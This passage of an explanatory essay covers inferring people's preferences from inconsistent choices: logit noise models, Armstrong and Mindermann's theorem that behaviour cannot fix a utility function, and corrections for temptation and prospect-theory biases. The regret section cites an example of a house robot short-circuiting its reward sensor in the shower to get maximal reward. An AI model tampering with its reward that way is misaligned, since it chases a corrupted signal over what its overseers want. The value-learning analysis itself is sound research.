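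Choices among sure things wouldn't be enough. Suppose that a man ranks four prizes beach, mountains, book, record on half of all days, and mountains, beach, record, book on the other half. A second man ranks them beach, mountains, record, book on half of all days, and mountains, beach, book, record on the other half. Whichever of these prizes we offer, the first man chooses each one as often as the second man does. We can tell them apart by offering all four even gambles between a holiday (beach or mountains) and a small prize (book or record). The first man picks beach with book or mountains with record, while the second picks beach with record or mountains with book.

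Lin notes that the distribution can describe one person whose preferences vary or a population of people who differ. The umbrella table could come from a hundred women, each of them consistent. If it comes from one woman, we still have to decide whether her taste each morning is what she wants that day or a deviation from some steadier preference. Some variants of the two models predict different behaviour. On a day when she is certain it won't rain, a woman with random tastes never takes the umbrella, while the least-squares logit line predicts that she takes it 23% of the time. But if she sometimes took it on such days, that would only show that random tastes don't explain all her choices, because we could always add occasional mistakes in acting on those tastes.

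### Learning from records of inconsistent behaviour

In computer science, Nielsen and Jensen's *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004) proposed two algorithms that treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function. According to LessWrong's entry on utility extraction, Nielsen and Jensen were the first to describe algorithms that could handle inconsistent behaviour. They used influence diagrams, which map a decision's uncertain events, available actions and utilities. They observed that researchers had several methods for learning the probabilities of the events from a database but had paid little attention to learning the utilities of the outcomes.

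A common way to learn from such records is Bayesian. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe the usual version, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible utility function, assumes that choices are approximately optimal, and works backwards from the choices. (Their own paper is about people whose departures from the optimum are systematic, which calls for models of specific biases.)

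Suppose the observer considers only two candidates for the umbrella woman, the 7:3 and 9:1 lines from the table of fits. On a morning when she thinks rain has probability 0.1, the first gives her a 73% chance of leaving the umbrella and the second gives 50%. Each time she leaves it, the odds on the first candidate rise by a factor of about 1.46, and each time she takes it they fall by nearly half. If she leaves it on 73 of a hundred such mornings, the odds shift towards 7:3 by a factor of about 59,000. A hundred mornings at 0.9 shift them towards 9:1 by a factor of about 65. The conclusion therefore depends on the mix of mornings in the record, and the observer ends up nearly certain of one candidate although neither fits her behaviour.

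### Mistakes that repeat

A long record averages out random errors, but not errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose another woman wants her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%, but it hangs behind the door and she overlooks it seven mornings out of eight. She takes it about 12% of the time at beliefs of both 0.5 and 0.9, so her log-odds are about −2 at both. The line through these two points is flat, which gives λb = 2 and λa = −2. Under the logit model, this would mean that she dislikes having an umbrella in the rain as much as she dislikes carrying one on a dry day. An observer who uses the model will therefore mistake her forgetfulness for a strong preference for getting wet, and will become more confident in this conclusion as the record grows.

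Systematic errors can also cancel each other out. In Allais's two choices, after subtracting the shared parts, the difference in expected utility between options 1 and 2 is the same as between options 3 and 4. A logit chooser with a fixed precision must therefore choose option 1 over option 2 as often as option 3 over option 4. So must someone with random tastes, because any utility function that favours option 1 in the first choice also favours option 3 in the second. If someone instead chooses option 1 88% of the time in the first choice and option 4 88% of the time in the second, the log-odds are about 2 and −2. The single value that fits both choices best is 0, so the observer concludes that this person is indifferent, even though they have clear and stable leanings in both choices.

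Researchers have long known about this weakness. In a supplement to their paper, Gul and Pesendorfer remark that experimenters looking for violations of expected utility have concentrated on the independence condition. One response is to let each day's preferences violate independence too. Lin shows that the frequencies still determine the distribution of preferences in one such model, disappointment aversion, where prizes can count for less if they are better than the gamble as a whole. In another, weighted expected utility, the frequencies determine the distribution with three prizes but not with four or more.

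### Risk aversion that runs backwards

The logit model can also mislead when the person really is a logit chooser. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a working paper of 2015 that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018, the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester consider a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $1. They use a standard family of utility functions for money,

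u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1 − ω),

where ω measures risk aversion (at ω = 1 the formula becomes log m). Someone with ω = 0 cares only about the average payoff and prefers the gamble. Anyone with ω above about 0.19 prefers the $5. More cautious people ought to take the gamble less often, but with λ = 1 the logit formula gives:

| Risk aversion ω | How often the person takes the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
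| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

When ω is above 0.75, the more someone dislikes risk, the more often they gamble. An observer who sees a person gamble a third of the time can't tell whether ω is about 0.32 or about 2. If someone almost never gambles, no value of ω fits at this level of noise.

This happens because the formula gives smaller utilities for all these prizes as ω grows, so the difference between the two options shrinks while the noise stays the same size. The shrinking has no meaning by itself, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but with noise of a fixed size it changes how often the person is predicted to make a mistake.

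Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the randomness into ω itself. A person then takes the gamble on days when their risk aversion falls below 0.19, which always happens less often for people who are more cautious on average. When they applied both methods to an experiment with 253 subjects, the estimate of average risk aversion was 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in ω. Among the most cautious subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The two estimates of impatience in the same experiment were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26.

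Estimating each person's noise separately seems an obvious remedy. Keffert and Schweizer (2024) tried this in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, using data from the same experiment. Their estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range when they assumed the same noise for everyone, but most agreed with those from other models when they let the noise differ between people.

Sung and Wincelberg show that this doesn't remove the problem. In their example, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and less noisy. Offered $14 for sure or an even chance of $6 or $22, she takes the sure sum 64% of the time and he takes it 63% of the time. If we triple all the amounts, the fitted models predict 68% for her and 77% for him, so the more risk-averse person now gambles more. They prove that with this family of utility functions, some such reversal occurs however the noise differs between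 two people, even if it also varies continuously with the options. They recommend using other families.

Keffert and Schweizer think the critics ask for too much. An extremely cautious person judges a gamble almost entirely by its worst outcome. If two gambles have the same worst outcome and one has riskier prizes at the top, she will be close to indifferent between them, while a moderately cautious person clearly prefers the safer one. The more cautious person can then reasonably choose the riskier gamble more often. This defence doesn't cover the choice between $5 and the gamble, where the worst outcomes differ, and Keffert and Schweizer share the worry about adding noise to expected utilities there. They would add it to something measured in money, such as the certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person likes exactly as much as a gamble. The 2026 paper *Measuring Economic Preferences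 in the Presence of Noise* also treats noise in certainty equivalents and noise in expected utility as separate cases. Adding noise to certainty equivalents restores the sensible pattern for choices between a gamble and a sure sum, but for choices between two gambles it does so only with some utility functions.

Keffert and Schweizer also mention that these models appeal to anyone who wants to help people, because the models split behaviour into preferences, which a policymaker should serve, and errors, which a policymaker should ignore. This split "comes for free" because the modeller assumed it at the start, by writing down a utility function and adding noise.

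### Where the model works

Treating inconsistency as noise works best in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving, which Christiano had in mind. Economists use the same approach to study policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danes' preferences from the cars they owned and traded. They calculated that Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions by lowering that tax and raising the tax on petrol. The claim about welfare depends on the assumption that, apart from noise, Danes' decisions about cars are right for them.

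A helper in a narrow domain may not need an exact answer either. The four estimates for the umbrella woman run from 19:11 to 9:1, but the switching points they imply all lie between a 10% and a 37% chance of rain. Whichever estimate the helper used, it would leave the umbrella at home below that range and hand it to her above it. But for the woman whose umbrella hangs behind the door, a helper using the same method would leave the umbrella there even in a downpour.

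## Why do beliefs and decisions not determine the utility function?

Logit choice is the wrong error model for the woman who overlooks the umbrella behind her door. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer can't identify the right one from her complete decision rule alone. They also argued that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, doesn't help. They proved only part of this claim, and the rest is still in dispute.

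### Every utility function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever connects a person's wants to her actions, including all her rationality and biases. Formally, a planner f is a function that takes a utility function u and returns a decision rule. "Maximise expected utility" is one planner, and "maximise expected utility, but overlook anything hanging behind a door" is another. If f(u) = h, the pair (f, u) is a decomposition of the decision rule h.

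The observer knows h and wants to find u. But for any decision rule h and any utility function u, there is a planner f such that f(u) = h. To prove this, let f be the planner that returns h for every utility function. Then f(u) = h, so (f, u) is a decomposition of h.

Any planner that can produce h does so with some utility function. An observer who assumes the wrong planner may therefore find a utility function that fits perfectly, and will then be unable to detect the mistake from the data.

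A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. To work out how likely the woman's behaviour would be if she had utility function u, the observer must average over the planners she might have, weighting each by its probability. The observer can't get those probabilities from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

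Even a consistent person's decisions leave some ambiguity about her utility function, but it is either harmless, like the choice of unit, or disappears when we observe her in new environments. The ambiguity for an inconsistent person is not harmless, and new observations can't remove it because the decision rule h already covers every environment. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because speaking is an action, so her answer is already part of h. Depending on which planner we assume, that answer is honest, mistaken or a lie.

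### The woman who wants to get wet

With a = 3, b = 1 and a precision that varies from row to row, the logit model fits the umbrella table. It fits equally well if we reverse the signs of a, b and the precision:

| Her probability of rain | How often she takes the umbrella | Gain from taking it, if she wants to stay dry | Precision | Gain from taking it, if she wants to get wet | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
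| 0.1 | 27% | −0.6 | 1.67 | 0.6 | −1.67 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 2.6 | 0.77 | −2.6 | −0.77 |

The gain multiplied by the precision is the same in both cases, so the log-odds are too. On the second reading, she would rather get soaked than have an umbrella in the rain, and she likes carrying one in the sun, but her negative precision means she tends to choose the option she likes less. A helper who accepted the first reading would hand her the umbrella when rain was likely, and one who accepted the second would take it away.

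*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum essay with an early version of the theorem, gives an example in which we know even the agent's inner workings. The agent, called H, can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press a third button, X. H's entire program is to press button 0 until someone presses X, then press button 1 until someone presses X again, and so on.

H may want to press button 0, in which case pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. H may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, so H always does what it wants.

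Some readers of the essay objected that H is too simple to have wants, and one asked what a retractable pen values. The author replied that many human values behave like H, because they shift with random considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. The objection also doesn't help the observer much, because saying that H wants nothing is a fourth decomposition, with a utility of zero for everything, and H's behaviour doesn't establish that one either.

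### Adding beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann's planners take only a reward function as input. When we know a person's beliefs, we can also give them to the planner f and require that f(u, p, s) = h(p, s) for every belief p and situation s, where u is the utility function and h(p, s) is the person's decision. The following extension is not in their paper, although its first step only treats the belief as part of the person's state. If f ignores u and returns h(p, s), every utility function again fits the person's decisions.

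This planner uses beliefs only to look up a row in the table. Almost any a and b will still fit if we require it to use beliefs properly, so that the woman's chance of taking the umbrella depends on her belief only through her expected gain, p · a − (1 − p) · b. For example, let a be 1 and b be 9, so that she minds carrying the umbrella on a dry day nine times as much as being without it in the rain. Her expected gain is then −8 in the first row, −4 in the second and 0 in the third. An error model reproduces the table exactly if she takes the umbrella 27% of the time when the gain is −8, 73% when it is −4 and 88% when it is 0.

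That is an odd error model, and it would probably fail if it also had to fit all her other decisions. But that requirement couldn't determine the sign of her utilities, because we can always reverse both the error model and the utilities without changing the predicted decisions.

The same is true of a consistent woman who takes the umbrella whenever her belief in rain is above 0.3. She is indifferent at 0.3, so a:b is 7:3 whether she maximises or minimises expected utility. Both numbers are positive if she maximises it and negative if she minimises it. We can therefore infer the ratio from her beliefs and decisions, but not whether she wants to be dry.

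### How much a helper could lose

A helper who doesn't know the true utility function could try to act cautiously, so as not to do too badly whatever it turns out to be. Regret measures how badly the helper does: it is the value the person loses, by her true utility function, because the helper didn't follow the best plan. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show that caution has limited value:

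worst-case regret of any plan ≥ ½ · worst-case regret of the worst plan.

Everitt and colleagues studied AI systems that observe a false reward. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If the robot doesn't know what kinds of corruption are possible, it can't conclude that the shower is bad, because the reward for baking cakes might be the corrupt one and the shower might really be good.

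To prove the bound, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the helper acts for t steps. Compare any reward function r with its opposite, 1 − r. If the observer makes no assumptions about corruption, or about planners, the same evidence fits both. A plan that earns G in total under r earns t − G under the opposite. Let M be the most that any plan could earn under r, and m the least. The most that any plan could earn under the opposite is then t − m. The helper's regret is

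- M − G if r is the true reward function, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m if the opposite is.

The two add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible plan under r, so at least one of them must be at least half of that. Choosing the r that maximizes M − m gives the theorem.

For instance, suppose that on each of 100 rainy mornings the helper decides whether to give the woman her umbrella, and each right decision is worth 1. If it always gives her the umbrella, its regret is 0 if she wants to stay dry and 100 if she wants to get wet. If it tosses a coin every morning, its expected regret is 50 either way, and no plan can guarantee a lower expected regret.

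A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought this part contained little new, because the planner plays the role of the corruption. The reviewer considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

The bound concerns only the worst case. If we had reason to think it very unlikely that the woman wants to get wet, the helper could ignore that possibility and expect to do well. Researchers usually get around such theorems by giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability, and it sounds simpler that she wants to stay dry than that she wants to get wet and keeps failing.

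### Three very simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain them all. The usual way of turning complexity into probabilities halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program length.

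They then describe three degenerate decompositions, which fit any decision rule h but are useless to a helper:

| Planner | Utility function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns h for every utility function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what h prescribes, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do exactly what she does |
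| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what h prescribes, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always does what she hates most |

(The greedy planners always pick a single action. To reproduce a choice that she makes 73% of the time, we can include a random number in the situation and let it settle what she does that morning.)

We can build all three from any other decomposition. Write −f for the planner that treats every utility function as f would treat its negative, so that (−f)(u) = f(−u). Armstrong and Mindermann define four operations on a pair (f, u) that fits h:

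- F₁: run the planner on the utility function to get h, build the indifferent planner for h, and attach a utility of zero.
- F₂: run the planner to get h, build the reward function that gives 1 for following h, and attach the greedy planner.
- F₃: do the same as F₂, then reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function.
- F₄: reverse the signs of the original pair, giving (−f, −u).

The last pair fits h because (−f)(−u) = f(u) = h. It is the general form of the woman who wants to get wet.

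Each operation should take only a short piece of code. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop that goes through the available actions and remembers the best so far. How short the code is depends on the programming language, and one could design a perverse language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true decomposition and every other pair takes a huge program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of the four operations ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair:

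K(F(f, u)) ≤ K(f, u) + c,

where K is complexity and F is any of the four. What makes a language reasonable in general is an old unsolved problem, so their definition leaves it to us to judge which values of c are small enough.

They prove two propositions about c-reasonable languages. The first is that the degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the simplest. Applying F₁ to the simplest pair that fits h gives the indifferent planner with zero utility, which by definition is at most c bits more complex than that pair. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two degenerate decompositions.

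The second proposition is that (−f, −u) has the same complexity as (f, u), again to within c bits. This holds because F₄ turns each pair into the other, and each application adds at most c bits.

The size of c therefore matters. If the simplest decomposition takes a billion bits and c is 1,000, the degenerate ones are at most a millionth longer. The NIPS reviewer worried that a similar constant in an earlier draft might be large enough to make the result unimpressive.

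In a talk about the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones such as "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision we make is the best possible. The greedy decomposition is one such explanation.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to compute what h prescribes once for every available action, but not against the indifferent planner, which is about as fast as h itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs can also be fast if planners can read the code of the reward function. Penalising only complicated utility functions would favour the indifferent planner, whose utility function is zero, and penalising only complicated planners would favour the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the utility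 function to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

### The part without a proof

The argument so far does not rule out that the true decomposition is as simple as the degenerate ones, or a little simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational, is considerably more complex. They call their arguments for this mostly qualitative, since anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely would probably have solved the whole problem.

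One argument is that human irrationality is full of detail. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A planner has to reproduce the size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so including "people are influenced by irrelevant numbers" isn't enough. A reasonable decomposition contains enough information to calculate how far the person falls short of her best option in every situation. The degenerate ones contain almost no such information, because she never falls short in the first two and always falls short by the same amount in the third.

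They also argue that much of this detail depends on who is judging the behaviour. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree about Allais's choices, and some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. A decomposition that someone finds reasonable would therefore contain information about that person's culture, personality and recent conversations, none of which is in h.

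Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say this suggests, but does not prove, that no such procedure exists.

### Could the true decomposition be the simplest?

One critic accepts the two propositions but thinks these arguments are insufficient. The critic says Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that a reasonable decomposition is more complex than the shortest program that produces h, not just that it is complex, because h itself is enormously complex.

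Suppose the woman's brain does contain a set of wants and some machinery for pursuing them. The shortest program that produces her behaviour might then run this machinery on these wants. The indifferent planner needs a program for h, and the shortest one would contain the true planner and the true utility function. The degenerate decomposition would be the true one plus a few extra lines, so a search for the simplest pair would find the true one first. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove.

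The critic's other objection is that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and that split has degenerate versions too. The law could be "this history happens", with no initial conditions, or the initial conditions could be the entire history, with a law that does nothing. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists still haven't found them all after centuries of looking. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor can't in principle find the laws of physics.

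*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, explains why physics is different. It describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but an engineer could use either theory, because their predictions are identical. When two utility functions predict the same human behaviour, the choice between them still matters, because an AI system might act very differently depending on which one it maximised. A reader of the essay gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One helper might decide that the coffee is a mistake and help her to cut down. Another might notice that people who try heroin go on to want it, and decide that her mistake is not having tried it.

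The critic answers that we use physics both to predict and to ask what would have happened if things had been different, such as if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law were "this history happens", posting the codes would have done no harm, because nothing could change the history. So physicists need the right split too.

This is true when they have only one history to go on, but the observer in our problem has the whole of h. The equivalent in physics would be a record of what happens from every possible starting point. A physicist with that record could look up the answer to any "what if" question without deciding between theories. The observer can likewise use h to look up what the woman would do in any situation, but still doesn't know what she wants.

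The objection about the shortest program is harder to answer. Armstrong's argument is based on information. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* describes six pairs of preferences and biases that all produce the same behaviour. If we have no other reason to favour one of them, picking out the genuine pair takes about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) that the behaviour doesn't contain. For a whole human, there are vastly more possible pairs. A reasonable decomposition determines both her behaviour and her mistakes, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces both. It would be nearly as simple as her behaviour alone only if a short program could work out her mistakes from her behaviour, and nobody has found one.

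The critic replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for h runs the true planner on the true utility function, then looking inside that program is a short way to work out her mistakes. The critic seems to be right about this. Nobody has ever had a complete decision rule to examine, let alone the shortest program for one, so it isn't surprising that nobody has found the procedure. The true decomposition also wouldn't need to be much shorter than its rivals. If it were ten bits shorter than a given rival, it would be about a thousand times more probable.

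Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore not shown that Occam's razor fails. But it succeeds only if the shortest program for a person's behaviour consists of a utility function and something that acts on it, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's picture of many interacting processes. The critic also thinks the shortest program will probably have many components, leaving people to argue about which are the person's wants and which are her limitations.

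Even if the program did divide neatly in two, the sign of her utilities would still be a problem. An instruction to pick the option with the highest expected utility is about as long as an instruction to pick the one with the lowest, and a utility function that favours staying dry is about as long as one that favours getting wet. The true decomposition may therefore be less than ten bits shorter than its opposite. To rule out that she wants to get wet, an observer has to assume that she takes the better action more often than the worse one, as in the middle row of the umbrella table. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because watching her could never confirm it.

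## Can a known bias be removed?

The woman whose umbrella hangs behind the door takes it on about 12% of mornings, whether she thinks the chance of rain is 50% or 90%. An observer who assumed logit choice concluded that she likes getting wet. Suppose the observer instead knows that she notices the umbrella on only one morning in eight, or 12.5% of mornings. Then in both cases she must take it every time she notices it. If she never takes it when she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, her switching point is between 10% and 50%, and a:b is between 1:1 and 9:1.

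This works because the observer knew part of the planner before looking at her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule that out, since it concerns observers who know only the decision rule h. For other biases, the observer likewise writes down a planner f that contains the bias, then looks for utility functions u for which f(u, p, s) = h(p, s). Psychologists have measured a few biases closely enough to make this possible.

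### Temptation

Some people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, they switch to the $100. A constant discount factor β can't produce this switch, because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by β³⁰, which doesn't change their order.

Hyperbolic discounting is a bias that can be removed. It divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + k·d, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a person must choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Today, the $110 is worth $55 to them, so they prefer the $100. Thirty days earlier, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, so they prefer the $110.

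Evans and colleagues built this bias into a planner. They had in mind people like a smoker who wants to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model that treats his smoking as the best choice plus noise may predict it very well and still be wrong about what he values.

Their planner is a logit chooser whose expected utilities depend on a delay d:

P(a | s, d) ∝ e^(λ · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

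The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", s′ is the next state and a′ is what she expects to do there. When she actually acts, d is 0. The second equation refers to itself because the value of an action depends on what she expects to do afterwards, until the end of the plan.

A person can predict her next action, a′, in two ways. A naive person uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which means she expects to weigh rewards then just as she does now. A sophisticated person uses P(a′ | s′, 0) because she knows that immediate rewards will tempt her when she gets there.

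In examples from Evans and colleagues, people walk around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so her walk was inefficient whichever food she prefers. Beth has similar tastes, but takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let k be 1 per minute, and let doughnuts be worth 10 and the café 18:

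| Destination | Minutes away at the start | Value at the start | Minutes away after five minutes on the short route | Value then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.67 | – | – |
| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 6 | 1.43 | 1 | 5 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Café by the long route | 9 | 1.8 | – | – |

At the start, Alice likes the short route to the café best. Five minutes later, the doughnuts are worth more to her. Beth foresees this change and knows she would end up at the second doughnut shop, worth 1.43, if she took the short route, so she takes the long route, worth 1.8.

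An observer who knows this planner can infer the café's value from each walk. If doughnuts are worth 10, the café must be worth more than 15 to Alice, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 20, or she would have walked on to it. Beth's café must be worth between 16.7 and 20. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it she could have taken the short route without stopping for doughnuts. Alice's walk also rules out a k of 0.1, because any café good enough to set out for would then be good enough to walk on to.

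The planner can contain false beliefs too. Evans and colleagues give the walker a probability for each possible state of the world, which she updates by Bayes's rule as she sees more. They then average the expected utility of each action over those states. Someone who takes Beth's route may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. We have to weigh this explanation against temptation if we are uncertain about her beliefs, but we can discard it if we know that she knew the shop was closed.

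Evans and colleagues estimated each walker's bias rather than assuming they knew it exactly. Each of their hypotheses specified a utility function, a set of beliefs, a level of noise, a value of k, and whether the walker was naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. They gave equal prior probability to all values within fixed ranges, then calculated how likely each hypothesis made the observed walk. They could estimate and remove the bias only within the family of planners they had written down beforehand.

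In one of their examples, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions and takes Beth's detour to the café on a third. Counting visits suggests that this person prefers doughnuts, and a model without temptation leads to the same conclusion because it treats the detour as noise. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and a higher one if the observer thinks very noisy behaviour is unlikely.

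### Human judges

A record of a walk doesn't include what the walker wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

One group of 120 judges learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Other judges, who saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the walker believed, wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They gave explanations involving false beliefs or plain preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that Alice's counterpart "did not know there was a closer location". The model and the judges ranked the same three explanations highest. Knowing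 a person's beliefs therefore rules out some of the strongest alternatives to bias as an explanation.

The evidence about the three trips is weaker. Of 50 judges, 27 (54%) thought that the person preferred the café, which is close to the model's 0.59. But 50 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about two times in three. The result suggests that people don't simply count visits, since the doughnut shop had twice as many, but it hardly shows that they infer a preference for the café.

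*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) used a larger set of experiments to test whether people infer preferences by inverting a model of choice, in this case logit choice. Suppose someone picks a bag containing candy X over two other bags, one containing candy A and the other candy B. Each candy is worth 1 or 2 to this person, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After the choice, Bayes's rule raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.4 to about 0.56. If every bag had contained X, that probability would have stayed at 0.4.

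Jern and colleagues asked 43 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the model's, though the model was not adjusted to fit the data. Another 42 students ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies, by how strongly each suggested that the chooser could tolerate shock X. The correlation was then 0.90. A probit model did about as well as the logit model.

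The model also resolved a puzzle from a 1974 experiment. Choosing a bag that contains candy X is stronger evidence of liking X when the bag holds fewer other candies, and when the person turns down more candies. These two principles conflict when one person chooses X alone over C or E, and another chooses a bag of X and A over a bag of B and C or a bag of D and E. Under the model, the first person's choice is stronger evidence, because if X is the best possible candy, no other single candy can beat it, but another pair might still beat X and A. Participants also judged the first person's choice to be stronger evidence.

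In a third experiment, 30 people judged that someone who made the same choice repeatedly had a stronger preference than someone who made it once. If the person always took the best option, repeating the choice would add no information, so the judges must have allowed for some randomness or hidden reasons.

People seem to learn to make such inferences early. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes evidence that children recognise by around 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. People also use information beyond the choices themselves, such as decision speed, which a decision rule doesn't include. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that faster decisions indicate stronger preferences.

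Agreement with human judges can't prove that a model is right. The choosers in these experiments were hypothetical, so they had no true preferences to check the model against. If the judges share a mistaken idea about temptation, a model that matches their judgments will contain the same mistake. Evans and colleagues listed an alternative to human judgment as a priority for later work.

### Correcting a utility for prospect theory

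Economists have measured the biases in prospect theory better than they have measured temptation. In this theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones (probability weighting). They also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain (loss aversion).

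Both distort the standard gamble, a method of measuring utility by finding where someone switches from a sure thing to a gamble. The method relies on expected utility theory. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) warn that if the theory misdescribes people, decision analysts will measure the wrong utilities and give advice that isn't in their clients' interests.

Take again the person who gives up a certain $1 million for a gamble between $5 million and nothing only if the chance of winning exceeds 0.9. Her uncorrected utility for $1 million is 0.9, with nothing at 0 and $5 million at 1. To correct it, we can use the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992:

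w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and found that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. A person who thinks of the certain million as already hers will see $5 million as a gain of 1 − u and nothing as a loss of u, where u is the utility we want. At the switching point the two balance:

w(0.9) · (1 − u) = 2.25 · w(0.1) · u.

With the gain formula on the left and the loss formula on the right, this becomes 0.71 · (1 − u) = 2.25 · 0.17 · u, so u is about 0.65. If the chance of winning is 80%, a helper who used the uncorrected estimate of 0.9 would tell her to keep the million, while one who used 0.65 would tell her to gamble.

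Analysts can also use the certainty equivalence method, in which they fix the chances and ask the person which sure sum is as good as the gamble. She has no certain $1 million to lose here, so we can treat both prizes as gains, which gives u = w(p). If her true u is 0.65, she will name $1 million when the chance of winning is about 0.85. An analyst who applied expected utility theory to both answers would get 0.85 from this method and 0.9 from the other for the same sum of money.

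Because of such discrepancies, *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed correcting measured utilities with prospect theory's published estimates. In the paper's experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. This supports the paper's description of the bias more strongly than a good fit to one set of choices would, because the size of the correction wasn't chosen to make the methods agree. However, both methods could still give the same wrong utility after the correction.

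Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the correction for cases where an analyst can't work through the biases with the person. The correction uses average estimates, but individuals differ. For example, if our gambler weighs losses no more than gains, the same switching point gives u = 0.81 instead of 0.65.

Allais's choices show how much a stated bias can achieve. Expected utility theory can't fit someone who takes option 1 over option 2 and option 4 over option 3. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the best prize in a gamble gets weight w of its probability, and the best two prizes together get weight w of their combined probability. If we treat all the prizes as gains and give $5 million a utility of 1, the two preferences become

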